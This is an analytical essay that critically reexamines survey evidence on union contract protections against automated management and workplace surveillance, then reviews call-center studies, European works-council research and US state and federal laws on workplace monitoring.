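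Both results can be true if other public employees report far more provisions than members of the four unions do. Government workers make up about half of all union members. If they were also half of the sample, they would number 817, and about 310 of them would have to report a provision to reach 38 percent. Members of the four unions account for only about 81 of those reports, so 229 of the other 390 public employees, or 59 percent, would have to report one.

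That rate is higher than any union's in the table, but it is possible. The summary lists the Postal Service and protective services, such as policing and firefighting, among the sectors where provisions were most common, and SEIU also represents many government workers. The required rate would fall if some of the 427 work for private hospitals or nonprofits, or if there were a modest gap between public- and private-sector coverage. If public-sector coverage were 33 percent, for example, the required rate for the other public employees would be only 48 percent.

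The public-sector average therefore seems to combine two very different groups. Teachers and general government staff report little protection, while postal workers, police officers and firefighters report a good deal. The finding that the two sectors are equal is a poor guide to the protection in a teacher's contract.

### Sectors with more monitoring

According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary, reported coverage was highest in professional, financial, information and business services, with construction and transportation also near the top. It was lowest in education, retail and manufacturing.

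The result for financial services is the least reliable, with only 23 respondents and a margin of error of more than 20 points. Hertel-Fernandez warns against reading much into it. Only 1.0 percent of workers in finance and insurance belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), so a few careless respondents who wrongly claimed membership could change the figure considerably.

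Hertel-Fernandez compared reported union contract protections with exposure to automated management and surveillance tools in his 2024 survey and found little relationship between them. Across nine industries, the relationship was "if anything" negative. He concludes that many workers face these tools in sectors where unions have won few protections against them.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) lists the industries where monitoring was above or below the national average of 68 percent. The table compares that list with the sectors where Hertel-Fernandez describes reported coverage as high or low.

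| Sector | Monitoring, 2024 | Reported coverage, 2025 | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Above average | High | Yes |
| Transportation | Above average | High | Yes |
| Education | Below average | Low | Yes |
| Retail | Above average | Low | No |
| Manufacturing | Above average | Low | No |
| Construction | Below average | High | No |

Three sectors match and three do not, which looks more like no relationship than a negative one. This sorting is crude, but exact percentages for nine industries would not settle the question either. With nine data points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant on a standard test. Some of the percentages are also likely to be imprecise, since the 2024 survey had only 1,273 respondents across all industries.

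The comparison also covers two different groups, since the 2024 figures describe all workers in an industry and the 2025 figures describe only its union members. In retail, 4 percent of workers are union members, so the exposure figure comes almost entirely from nonunion workers. Unionized supermarket cashiers may face more or less monitoring than the staff of a nonunion clothing chain, and the comparison cannot show which. Hertel-Fernandez could test the mismatch properly by asking the same union members about both their contracts and the tools their employers use.

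His treatment of transportation is inconsistent. The summary lists it among the sectors where provisions are most common, and he advises other union leaders to learn from transportation unions. But he also gives "transportation, warehousing, and utilities" as an example of a sector with high exposure that is not among those with more coverage. Health care is likewise presented as a model for other unions and also listed among heavily monitored sectors whose members do not necessarily report provisions. Coverage in transportation may be near the middle, which would fit the Teamsters' 39.2 percent, close to the national average, and would make the sector a poor example of either success or neglect.

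If the mismatch is real, union neglect is only one possible reason. An employer that depends heavily on monitoring has more to lose from restrictions and may resist them harder. A retail union with little bargaining power might reasonably put wages and predictable hours first.

### Preparing to strike and opening the talks

Hertel-Fernandez also asked the 985 members who could say when their last negotiations took place how their union had prepared for them. Reported coverage was higher when the union had prepared to strike and when it had invited members to bargaining sessions, by about 7 percentage points in each case. Both differences remained after he adjusted for sector, union, gender, education, race, age and region. After the adjustment, having ordinary members on the bargaining committee also predicted higher coverage. Seventy percent of respondents said their union had surveyed members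 about their priorities, but he does not link this practice to more provisions.

The seven-point difference is not large for a sample of this size. About 41 percent of these members said their union had opened its sessions, so the standard error of the comparison is roughly 3.6 points. The difference is about two standard errors from zero, and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points.

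The survey also does not show that open bargaining sessions or strike preparations win provisions. Members who attend bargaining sessions hear what is in the contract, so open sessions could raise reported coverage without adding any provisions. Strike preparations could have the same effect, because a union usually has to explain its demands before asking members to walk out. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that involving members may make them more aware of provisions as well as help win them.

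A dispute over technology could also lead to both the strike preparations and the clause, as the housekeepers' dispute did at Marriott. The strike there probably helped, but a survey would find the same combination of strike preparations and clause if the employer had been willing to agree to the clause without a strike.

Locals with experienced negotiators, a strike fund and active members are more likely to open their bargaining sessions, prepare a credible strike and write good technology language. Adjusting for the national union does not remove these differences, since one Teamsters local may be far better organized than another. Researchers could learn more about whether opening sessions helps by following the same locals through several contracts and checking whether the technology language improved afterward.

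Involving members is still sensible advice because those who attend open sessions are more likely to learn what they have won, even if the sessions don't produce better contracts.

### Race and the claim that unions narrow the gap

Black and Hispanic members were more likely than White members to report AMS provisions, and reported more of them. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of Black workers and 73 percent of Hispanic workers reported some form of electronic monitoring, compared with 65 percent of White workers. The differences were larger for automated scheduling, which 52 percent of Black, 46 percent of Hispanic and 30 percent of White workers reported, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Hertel-Fernandez concludes from these findings that collective bargaining "appears to be addressing" racial inequality in exposure to these practices.

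A contract provision does not necessarily reduce workers' exposure to monitoring. A Black warehouse worker whose employer must announce new cameras still works under the cameras. To show that unions narrow the gap in monitoring between Black and White workers, a researcher would have to find a smaller gap among unionized workers than among non-unionized ones. The 2024 survey probably included only a few dozen unionized Black workers, too few for a reliable comparison.

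He could claim more narrowly that unions give extra protection to the workers who face the most monitoring. That depends on how many of them have a union. Union membership in 2025 was 11.4 percent among Black workers, 9.9 percent among White workers and 8.9 percent among Hispanic workers. For Hispanic workers as a whole to be as likely as White workers to have a provision, Hispanic members would have to be about 11 percent more likely than White members to have one.

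Even a large advantage for Black union members would have little effect on the whole workforce. If half of Black members and 35 percent of White members had a provision, it would protect 5.7 percent of all Black workers and 3.5 percent of all White workers. That is a difference of about 2 points, compared with a 17-point gap in monitoring.

The racial pattern in provisions may also come from where people work. Hertel-Fernandez attributes the gap in monitoring to Black and Hispanic workers' concentration in more heavily monitored jobs. Similarly, if Black and Hispanic members are more likely to belong to SEIU and White members to the teachers' unions, the national figures would differ by race even if Black and White members of each union had identical contracts. Black and Hispanic members in SEIU would still benefit from their protections, but the pattern would reflect SEIU's success at bargaining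 or informing its members rather than a general effect of unions on racial inequality.

The size of the original gap is uncertain too. Mac, Yelin and colleagues reported in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers* that 42 percent of Hispanic workers and 33 percent of White workers said their employer tracked how quickly they worked. They describe the racial differences in their data as relatively small. They asked only California workers, and only about speed, so their result does not contradict the national one, but it suggests that the gap depends on the kind of monitoring.

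### Age, education and region

Younger members, men, members with less formal education and Southerners also reported more provisions. Some of these patterns probably reflect which unions people belong to. The two teachers' unions, for instance, account for 255 respondents and have low reported coverage. Because teachers usually have degrees, that alone would make provisions look rarer among graduates.

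In California, workers aged 18 to 24 were more than two and a half times as likely as the oldest workers to say their employer tracked their speed. Younger workers may therefore need protection most, but only 4.7 percent of American workers aged 16 to 24 belong to a union, compared with 12.6 percent of those aged 45 to 54. This may be starting to change. By the Economic Policy Institute's count, workers under 45 made up 428,000 of the 463,000 workers added to union contracts in 2025.

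The result for the South is harder to explain. Unions are generally weaker there, and some Southern public employees belong to unions that cannot legally sign a contract. Southern members might work in unusually well-organized workplaces or might overestimate their protection. Results for young and Hispanic members also warrant caution, because careless respondents may falsely claim to belong to those groups.

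### Why union workers report more monitoring

In the 2024 survey, 85 percent of unionized workers reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of nonunion workers. Unionized workers were also 82 percent more likely to report automated scheduling or task assignment. Either unionized workers' employers use more of these tools, or the workers are more likely to know about them.

Some evidence suggests that unionized workers are more aware of monitoring. They were more confident in saying what it was for, and 65 percent said it protected health and safety, compared with 37 percent of nonunion workers. An employer that has to notify the union about a camera system may also have to explain its purpose.

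Notice clauses alone cannot easily explain why the share of workers reporting monitoring is 21 points higher among union members than among nonunion workers. Suppose that without these clauses, members would report monitoring at the nonunion rate of 64 percent. Then only the remaining 36 percent could learn about it from a notice. About 23 percent of members report a notice clause, so even if every uninformed member with such a clause found out, the total would rise by only about 8 points (0.23 × 36). If 40 percent of members had notice clauses, which is roughly the figure if unsure members resemble the rest, the rise would be about 14 points. Union representatives and coworkers could inform members in other ways, but they would have to account for much of the gap.

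Unionized workers may simply work in places with more monitoring. In the same survey, 88 percent of workers at organizations with at least 1,000 people reported monitoring, compared with 43 percent at organizations with fewer than ten. Monitoring was also unusually common in government jobs, where union membership is more than five times as high as in the private sector. For example, a nurse at a large public hospital is more likely than a waiter at a family restaurant to have a union and to carry an electronic badge.

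The 2024 survey may also have counted some people without a union contract as unionized. Assuming everyone fell into one of the two groups, rates of 85 and 64 percent and an overall figure of 68.5 percent imply that about 21 percent of the sample was unionized, nearly double the national rate of union representation. One possible reason is that some respondents were managers or other staff at unionized workplaces whom the union did not represent. They would tend to work for large employers, which would widen the gap in monitoring.

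Mac and colleagues found no difference at all between union members and other workers in whether their work speed was monitored. They surveyed 4,014 working-age Californians in 2022 and 2023, using a random sample of cell phones rather than a panel of volunteers. This is good evidence against the idea that union members always report more monitoring, whether because they are monitored more or because they notice it more. But their question did not cover cameras, location tracking or computer monitoring, and workers could have said yes even if the only monitoring was a supervisor with a stopwatch.

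On this evidence, the size and type of workplace probably explain more of the national gap than contract clauses do. Researchers could check this by comparing employers' records of installed tools at union and nonunion workplaces of the same size in the same industry. If the records matched but the workers' answers differed, differences in workers' awareness of the tools would be the better explanation.

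### About 4 percent of workers

Union members who report an AMS provision make up 3.8 percent of American wage and salary workers, or about 5.6 million people. This is 38 percent of the 10.0 percent who belong to a union. If the 1.8 million nonmembers with union contracts have provisions at the same rate, the total rises to 4.3 percent.

The estimate is low even under generous assumptions. If every unsure member had a provision, 80 percent of members would have one. If the same share held for everyone with a union contract, including nonmembers, 9 percent of workers would have one. So unless many members wrongly answered "none of the above", more than nine in ten workers have none of the six protections in a union contract. Most of these workers, about 130 million, have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

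Low membership also changes which sectors look well protected. Finance ranks near the top when the survey counts only union members, but even if every union member in finance and insurance had a provision, they would make up only 1 percent of the industry's workers. Teachers' unions rank near the bottom, with reported coverage of about 19 percent, but 32.5 percent of workers in education, training and library jobs are union members, so about 6 percent of all workers in those jobs would be members reporting a provision. The same calculation gives about 5 percent in transportation and warehousing, using the Teamsters' rate, and less than 1 percent in retail, using the UFCW's rate. The retail figure is low much more because few workers are in a union than because contracts are weak. These figures treat each union as typical of its industry, which is only roughly true, but a difference in coverage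 of a few points would not change the order much.

The 4 percent estimate combines membership figures for 2025 with survey answers from the beginning of that year, and unions have since won new clauses. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union within CWA, told Axios that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Some of these may not be AMS provisions, since a clause about, say, AI-written articles does not govern monitoring or management. But after the interviews, President Trump's orders took bargaining rights from more than 1 million federal workers. If a quarter of them had an AMS provision, roughly the rate at AFGE, losing those contracts would lower the national estimate by about 0.2 percentage points.

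## Whether contract provisions give workers understanding and influence

To see whether contract provisions on automated management and surveillance make a difference, Hertel-Fernandez asked union members how far they agreed with two statements: "I understand how electronic and automated tracking tools affect my job" and "I have meaningful input into how technology is used at my job". The table gives the results from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The neutral share for understanding is 100 percent minus the shares for the other answers.

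| Answer | Understands tracking tools | Has input into technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree or strongly agree | 49% | 38% |
| Neither | about 17% | about 18% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 14% | 34% |
| Don't know | about 20% | about 10% |

Thirty-four percent of members said they lack input, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer to the question about it. The report's overview overstates this by saying that a majority of members "say they lack input", because that majority includes members who were neutral or did not know.

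The statement about input also covers every kind of technology. A teacher who chooses her own classroom software could agree with it while having no say over the cameras in the hallway. Hertel-Fernandez sometimes treats the answers as a measure of influence over AMS tools, but members were judging their input on technology in general.

### The knowledge-input gap

Members who said they understood the tools were much more likely to say they had input into technology. The share reporting input was 14 percent among those who strongly disagreed that they understood the tools, 21 percent among neutral members, 52 percent among those who agreed and 72 percent among those who strongly agreed.

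Many members still understood the tools but had no influence, a mismatch Hertel-Fernandez calls the knowledge-input gap. A member is in the gap if they agree that they understand the tools but disagree that they have input. The call-center agent with the low tone score would be in it if her employer had explained how the software scores tone but had never asked the agents whether to use it.

His estimate that "about a quarter of union members" are in the gap is too high. Of the 49 percent who understood the tools, between 52 and 72 percent reported input, so between 28 and 48 percent did not. That is between 14 and 24 percent of all members, and the figure could reach 24 percent only if nobody strongly agreed that they understood. The range also includes members who were neutral or unsure about their input, whom he excludes from the gap.

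The figures fit well if he meant a quarter of the members who understood the tools, which is about 12 percent of all members and leaves room for neutral answers. If he meant a quarter of the members who gave any opinion on their understanding, or about 20 percent of all members, then almost everyone who understood the tools but did not report input would have to have disagreed outright. The gap is therefore probably closer to one in eight members than one in four.

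### What the regressions found

Hertel-Fernandez then compared members who reported an AMS provision with those who did not. For each statement, he scored answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree" and left out members who answered "don't know". He used regressions to estimate the difference between the two groups while holding members' demographic characteristics, sector and union constant. The table shows the differences in points, taken from Equitable Growth's appendix.

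| Comparison | Understanding | Input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any provision, no controls | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Any provision, with controls | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Each added provision, no controls | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Each added provision, with controls | 0.15 | 0.21 |

With controls, members who reported a provision scored about half a step higher on understanding and three-quarters of a step higher on input than members who did not. A full step is the distance from "neither" to "agree". The standard errors are all 0.08 or less, so chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. The controls reduced the difference between the two groups by a little over a quarter.

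Hertel-Fernandez concludes that more comprehensive contracts are more likely to help workers understand the technology, but the regressions only weakly support this. If having any provision raised understanding by 0.76 points and further provisions added nothing, a regression on the number of provisions would still give about 0.19 points for each, because members with several provisions also have at least one. That is close to the actual 0.21. For input, the same calculation gives 0.26 against an actual 0.31, so extra provisions may matter somewhat more there. This rough check uses the distribution of provisions among all members and ignores the controls.

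The appendix gives a sample size of 1,456 for the regression on understanding without controls, which looks too high. If 20 percent of the 1,634 members did not know whether they understood the tools, about 1,307 remained. The sample size of 1,286 for the regression with controls is consistent with that. The regression on input with controls also has 1,456, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong column. Such a misprint would not affect the results.

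He must have counted members who were unsure what their contract contained as having no provision, as he did in his other comparisons. Only about 950 members could answer the contract question, yet every regression includes more than 1,280. Because 42 percent of members were unsure and about 20 percent chose "none of the above", roughly two-thirds of the comparison group did not know what their contract contained.

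He also found that members who reported more provisions were more likely to have an opinion. Each added provision was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having an opinion about understanding and a 3-point higher chance of having one about input. With controls, the differences were 5 and 2 points. For this result, the PDF edition of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report repeats coefficients from another table. One of them, 0.21, would mean that a member with six provisions was 126 points more likely to have an opinion than one with none, which is impossible.

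### From correlation to cause

Hertel-Fernandez writes that the regressions are "not causal" and that his survey cannot establish what contracts do. But he also writes that the provisions "appear to be working" for many members, and that collective bargaining "can be effective at increasing workers' knowledge and control". To get from the correlation to that conclusion, one needs four premises:

1. Members who report a provision have one, and members who don't report one mostly lack one.
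2. The provision came before the understanding or influence.
3. Employers follow the provision in ways that inform workers or give them a say.
4. No other difference between the two groups explains their answers.

Nobody has checked members' answers against their contracts, so it is uncertain which members have a provision, especially among those who were unsure. If many unsure members have provisions that help them without their knowledge, the regressions understate the benefit. If provisions help only members who know about them, much of the measured difference could come from knowing the contract rather than from its terms.

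The survey also can't show whether workers' influence came before or after the provision, because each member took it only once. Workers who already had influence may have used it to win the provision. For example, a union should find it easier to negotiate a technology committee at a hotel where managers already listen to housekeepers about a bad app.

Two workers at the same call center could also answer the survey differently under the same contract. One might be a shop steward, who represents the union on the job. She has read the contract, knows which software scores the calls and meets managers every month. The other has never opened the contract. The steward reports a notice provision and agrees with both statements, while her coworker answers "don't know" about the contract and disagrees with both. Hertel-Fernandez's regressions would count this difference as evidence that a provision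 helps, although the same provision covers both women. Controlling for union and sector would not correct this, because the two workers share the same union and sector.

Active unions could produce the same pattern across workplaces. Well-organized locals probably win more clauses, and their members would know more and feel they have more say even without those clauses. The controls do not measure how active a local is.

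Some respondents also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. They would report provisions and agree with both statements, since agreement was the positive answer each time. Suppose these people answer 5 on input and everyone else averages 3, whether or not they report a provision. If they made up one in ten of the members who reported a provision, they would account for 0.2 of the 1.03-point difference. They would have to make up about half of that group to account for all of it, which is hard to believe. A milder tendency to agree, spread over many more people, is harder to rule out. Hertel-Fernandez could check whether members who reported provisions also agreed more with unrelated statements elsewhere in the survey.

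Contract provisions probably help some members, since an employer that explains its software to workers should leave at least a few of them better informed. But the differences of 0.55 and 0.75 points likely overstate the effect, because the comparison group includes so many people who don't know what their contract says.

### Why limits on data collection predict neither answer

The six provisions did not all predict the same things. Hertel-Fernandez reports these relationships:

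| Provision | Predicts understanding | Predicts influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on collection | No | No |
| Access | No | Yes |
| Correction | Yes | Yes |
| Dispute | Yes | No |

The six provisions don't all predict both understanding and influence, which is some evidence that the results don't come only from respondents who say yes to everything. But the results don't fit a simple causal explanation very well either. Notice predicts influence even though it gives workers no power over a decision on its own, while a right to dispute decisions, which does give them some power, doesn't predict influence. Notice may lead to influence indirectly, if it lets the union object before the employer has installed the tool.

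Contract limits might not predict whether workers say they understand the technology or have influence over it, because limits work without involving the workers. If a contract stops an employer from scoring agents' tone, the agents may never hear that the software could have done it, and they have no occasion to give input.

Another possible explanation is that members often reported several provisions together, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of one from the rest. A relationship may also exist but be too weak to detect. The wording may also have confused people. The option described a contract requirement that the employer "limit what data collected through electronic monitoring" or automated tools "be collected", which is hard to follow.

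A contract limit can still protect workers who don't know about it. In Germany, a telecommunications union negotiated agreements that restrict managers' access to individual workers' performance data, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. Without access to a worker's score, a supervisor cannot reprimand her for it.

Limits on data collection may be growing more valuable. Sean O'Brady, who studies call centers at McMaster University, said in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs 2026) that managers who want to dismiss someone can now search transcripts made by language models and catch every error. Even top performers make mistakes, and arbitrators often don't see such evidence as targeted. Just-cause protection is weaker when an employer can find grounds to dismiss anyone. A limit on collection would prevent this kind of search because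 the employer would not have the transcripts. O'Brady also described a union agreement that forbids keyword searches to track calls, and workplaces in Germany and Italy that can monitor teams but not individuals.

A limit on monitoring is less likely to relieve workers' anxiety if they don't know about it. *Digital Monitoring and Job Satisfaction*, a survey of employees at large German organizations, distinguished the automatic storage of work data from the feeling of constant surveillance. Both were associated with lower job satisfaction, the feeling more strongly. An agent who wrongly believes that software is evaluating her tone may be as tense as one who is right. To relieve her anxiety, the union would have to win the limit and also make sure she knew about it.

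Some limits also depend on workers noticing violations. If a contract caps the number of calls a supervisor may monitor, someone has to count them. No one has to check for violations when the employer's system doesn't give managers the data.

### Enforcement in American call centers

The best American evidence on whether employers follow such clauses comes from call centers. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, surveyed 1,894 telecommunications workers in 2017 across six employers and 16 bargaining units, all represented by the same national union. Because every worker had a union, the study compared them by how effective they thought it was. They rated how helpful it had been with fair monitoring, training, protection from discipline and predictable schedules.

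Workers who rated the union one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) were 0.21 standard deviations less emotionally exhausted. O'Brady and Doellgast attribute 0.09 of that difference to better monitoring. Workers with effective unions were more likely to say that managers used monitoring data to develop their skills and that the performance metrics were reasonable, and workers who gave either answer tended to be less exhausted.

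These relationships are modest. Before any adjustment, the correlation between union ratings and exhaustion was −0.17, so the ratings account for only about 3 percent of the variation in exhaustion. Conditions were also poor overall, and union contracts had not made monitoring supportive in most of these workers' eyes. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers gave an average of 1.96 to the statement that their employer used monitoring data to develop their skills.

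The study has some of the same weaknesses as the 2025 survey. Workers answered all the questions at one time, so an exhausted worker might rate everything badly, including the union. Part of the union rating was about fair monitoring, which overlaps with the question on whether metrics were reasonable. Only 5.4 percent of the 34,959 workers in these units responded. O'Brady and Doellgast acknowledge the low response rate and the reliance on a single survey, and they checked their interpretation in interviews and focus groups with union representatives.

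Those conversations are more informative about how clauses work. One contract allowed managers to use only eight monitored calls a month for purposes that could lead to discipline. A union representative said managers might otherwise listen to 20 or 25 calls by one person they wanted to get rid of. At another employer, for more than 25 years, a letter attached to the contract had required managers to coach agents and give them a plan for improvement. The union believed the letter had shifted monitoring away from punishment.

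In other workplaces, the contract language was not enough. One official complained that managers exploited words like "could" and "may" in the contract. A steward described an agent who was on a year-long final warning because the company felt she hadn't made "a quality offer" to a customer. The steward filed a grievance and asked for the agent's training and coaching records. Another local gave mock awards to managers with bad monitoring practices and publicized them in its newsletters.

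A clause therefore seems to help most where someone is prepared to use it. This supports the premise that provisions can change what happens at work. But it also makes it more plausible that workers' understanding and influence come from having an active union, since the same stewards who enforce a clause also inform members and argue with managers about matters the contract doesn't cover.

### Bargaining in Germany, Norway and Canada

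Studies that include other countries can compare unions with different powers. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025), in *Worker Voice and Mutual Gains From Remote Performance Management*, studied call centers in Canada, the United States and Germany after the move to remote work. They found that strong collective voice kept electronic monitoring less intense, limited its use in discipline and led to more supportive coaching, especially where unions or other worker representatives had institutional power.

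*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compared call centers at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. The German company had a works council, an elected body that represents employees. German law requires management to reach agreement with the council on certain matters, including how technology monitors performance. According to *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023), the council's agreements required management to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out the company's digital plans for the next two years.

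In Norway, the company introduced new AI software and a system that could record workers' screens. The union and management could not agree, so the union went to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring system was illegal. Greco reports that the ruling gave the union enough leverage to bring management back to negotiations.

In both cases, worker representatives changed what an employer did, which is better evidence of influence than members' feelings about it. But two companies are too few to separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of the law behind it. An American union that copied the German text would not have the German council's power to withhold agreement, unless the contract itself required the union's consent.

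### Works councils and the amount of monitoring

Larger European studies suggest that worker representation does not reduce monitoring. In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) drew on a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 European workplaces, about 27 percent of which used data analytics to monitor performance. After adjustment for country, industry, size and other characteristics, such monitoring was 3.6 percentage points more common where workers had a union, works council or similar body. They attribute this to representatives negotiating rules on how employers use the data, which makes workers less hostile to monitoring and so makes it more worthwhile for employers.

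To better isolate the effect of representation, Belloc and colleagues used laws that give workers stronger rights to representation once a workplace reaches a certain size. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference between them may be due to representation. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, representation and monitoring were each 4.6 percentage points more common above it than below.

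The design is clever, but the equal jumps are suspicious. If the threshold affected monitoring only through representation, they imply an effect of 100 percentage points, meaning that every workplace that gained representation because of the threshold began monitoring as a result. That is implausible when the difference across the whole sample is only 3.6 points. Chance may have inflated the jump in monitoring, or something else may change at the same thresholds. The result was also statistically insignificant when the researchers narrowed the comparison or looked only at single-site firms. The study is decent evidence that representation doesn't stop employers from monitoring, but weaker evidence that it increases monitoring.

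Representation could still make monitoring easier to live with, but the results of two German studies are mixed. In *Works Councils as Gatekeepers*, Grund, Sliwka and Titz (2023) tracked employers and their employees over time. When employers adopted formal appraisals and feedback interviews, job satisfaction rose significantly more where there was a works council. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg tested preregistered hypotheses by surveying fewer than 400 blue-collar workers at 29 organizations. More electronic monitoring was associated with more stress, and they did not find that an influential works council weakened this relationship.

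Both studies may be right. Workers can respond during an appraisal interview, and a works council can make sure the interview is fair, but there is no such conversation when a machine logs the pace of work. The survey of blue-collar workers was also small, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Neither study measured understanding or influence, the two outcomes in the American survey.

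### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers can't randomly assign union contracts, but they could use contract expiration dates. Suppose a national union decides in 2027 to seek the same notice and explanation clause from every employer. Locals whose contracts expire in 2028 could win it years before those whose contracts expire in 2031. Because the parties set these dates earlier, for other reasons, the early locals should not be systematically more active than the late ones.

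The researchers would interview the same workers in both groups before 2028 and again a year or two later, then compare the changes. If understanding rose by 0.5 points in the early locals and by 0.2 in the late ones, they would attribute 0.3 points to the clause. The early group should include locals that sought the clause and failed to get it, since dropping them would leave only the stronger unions. The researchers would use the contract text to determine who is covered, so a steward and a coworker who doesn't know about the clause would be recorded as having the same coverage.

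Better outcome measures would help too. Researchers could ask workers which tools their employer uses and check the answers against the employer's records, instead of asking whether they understand the tools. To measure influence, they could count how often an employer changed or dropped a planned system after the union objected. Discipline records would show whether contract limits protect workers who don't know about them.

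Such a study would be large but feasible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference, it would need about 340 workers in each group, if answers have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Workers in the same local tend to give similar answers, which could roughly double that number. With 20 workers from each local, the study would then need around 34 locals per group. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the required sample somewhat.

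A union could run a cheaper experiment on its own by randomly choosing half of its locals that already have AMS provisions, explaining the provisions to members there, and surveying members of both halves six months later. This would measure the effect of knowing about a provision rather than of having one. If members in the informed locals reported much more understanding and influence than the others, with contracts unchanged, much of the correlation in the 2025 survey could come from awareness alone.

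## Laws that would protect workers without a union contract

Union contracts do not protect the roughly nine in ten American workers whom no union represents. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report, Hertel-Fernandez therefore recommends a "dual approach" in which unions bargain over AMS tools where they can, and governments regulate the tools directly in sectors and occupations where few workers have a union. He also suggests public funding for unions to study with employers how the tools affect workers, which would give negotiators some evidence to use.

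Most laws and bills on the subject cover both union and nonunion workers instead of singling out weakly unionized sectors. That seems wiser, because many union contracts have no provision on automated management or surveillance, and a retail chain may have a union in one city but not in another.

### Notice laws already in force

Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new hires in writing. The employee must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must also post it. The attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. Connecticut and Delaware have similar, older laws.

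A New York notice is much less informative than a good contract clause. Employers can copy the statute's wording that monitoring may happen "at any and all times and by any lawful means". A worker who signs this notice on her first day learns nothing from it about the tone-scoring software her employer buys three years later.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The law would not require an employer to disclose that it logs keystrokes if it did not use AI to act on them.

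California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, goes further but covers fewer workers. Large warehouses must give workers a written description of any quota. Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or work unsafely can request 90 days of their own speed data. In 2024 the state fined Amazon about $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses. The penalty was only $100 per violation, but the total can be large when an employer fails to inform thousands of workers. Amazon disputed the fines and said it had no fixed quotas.

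### California's two attempts

In 2025 the California Legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by state senator Jerry McNerney, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have required advance notice of automated decision systems. HR Dive reported that McNerney pointed to hundreds of "bossware" products on the market and to errors that had led to accidental firings.

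Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared McNerney's concerns but considered the rules too broad. In his veto message, he objected to notice requirements that would apply even to harmless tools. He also wanted to see what the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions would achieve first.

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947, as Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes. Newsom signed that one on 30 September. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reveal how much the Legislature cut along the way:

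| | Earlier drafts | The law as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has rights | Workers | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Data on request | A copy of the last 12 months of data used | A description of the data used |
| Lawsuits | Workers could sue for damages | The state and public prosecutors can sue |

The Legislature probably excluded most gig workers when it dropped "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver, and replaced "worker" with "employee". SB 947 also lacks SB 7's advance notice requirement, the part of that bill that would have been most useful to a union.

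The remaining duties take effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on the output of an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on the output must have a human corroborate it, using the underlying data or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision.

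Newsom signed three other workplace laws that day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions, AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, and SB 951 requires employers to mention AI in mass-layoff notices when it is a substantial cause. In Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the Berkeley Labor Center called this a "breakthrough moment" but said much more remained to be done. She also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring, which slightly overstates the gap, given the warehouse law.

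### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would go further than California. Senators introduced both on 18 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*, 2026). The Stop Spying Bosses Act deals with monitoring, and the No Robot Bosses Act deals with automated decisions.

The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit the collection and use of worker data to what is strictly necessary, according to the privacy group EPIC, which endorsed it. Employers could not use the data to watch workers' union activity, political or religious views, immigration status or off-duty conduct. They would have to disclose what data they collect, how they use it and who can see it, and let workers access and correct it. A new Privacy and Technology Division at the Department of Labor would enforce the rules and update them as the technology changes, according to Congressman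 Deluzio's office.

The No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying solely on automated tools for employment decisions, require bias testing and annual audit disclosures, and let employees appeal to a human, according to The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act*. The House version dates from December 2025 and would apply to employers with at least 11 workers. PolicyRisk's *HR6371* (2025), a bill tracker's summary, adds that employers would have to provide full documentation within seven days of a decision, that appeals would go to a different person, and that workers could choose a human manager instead of an automated one.

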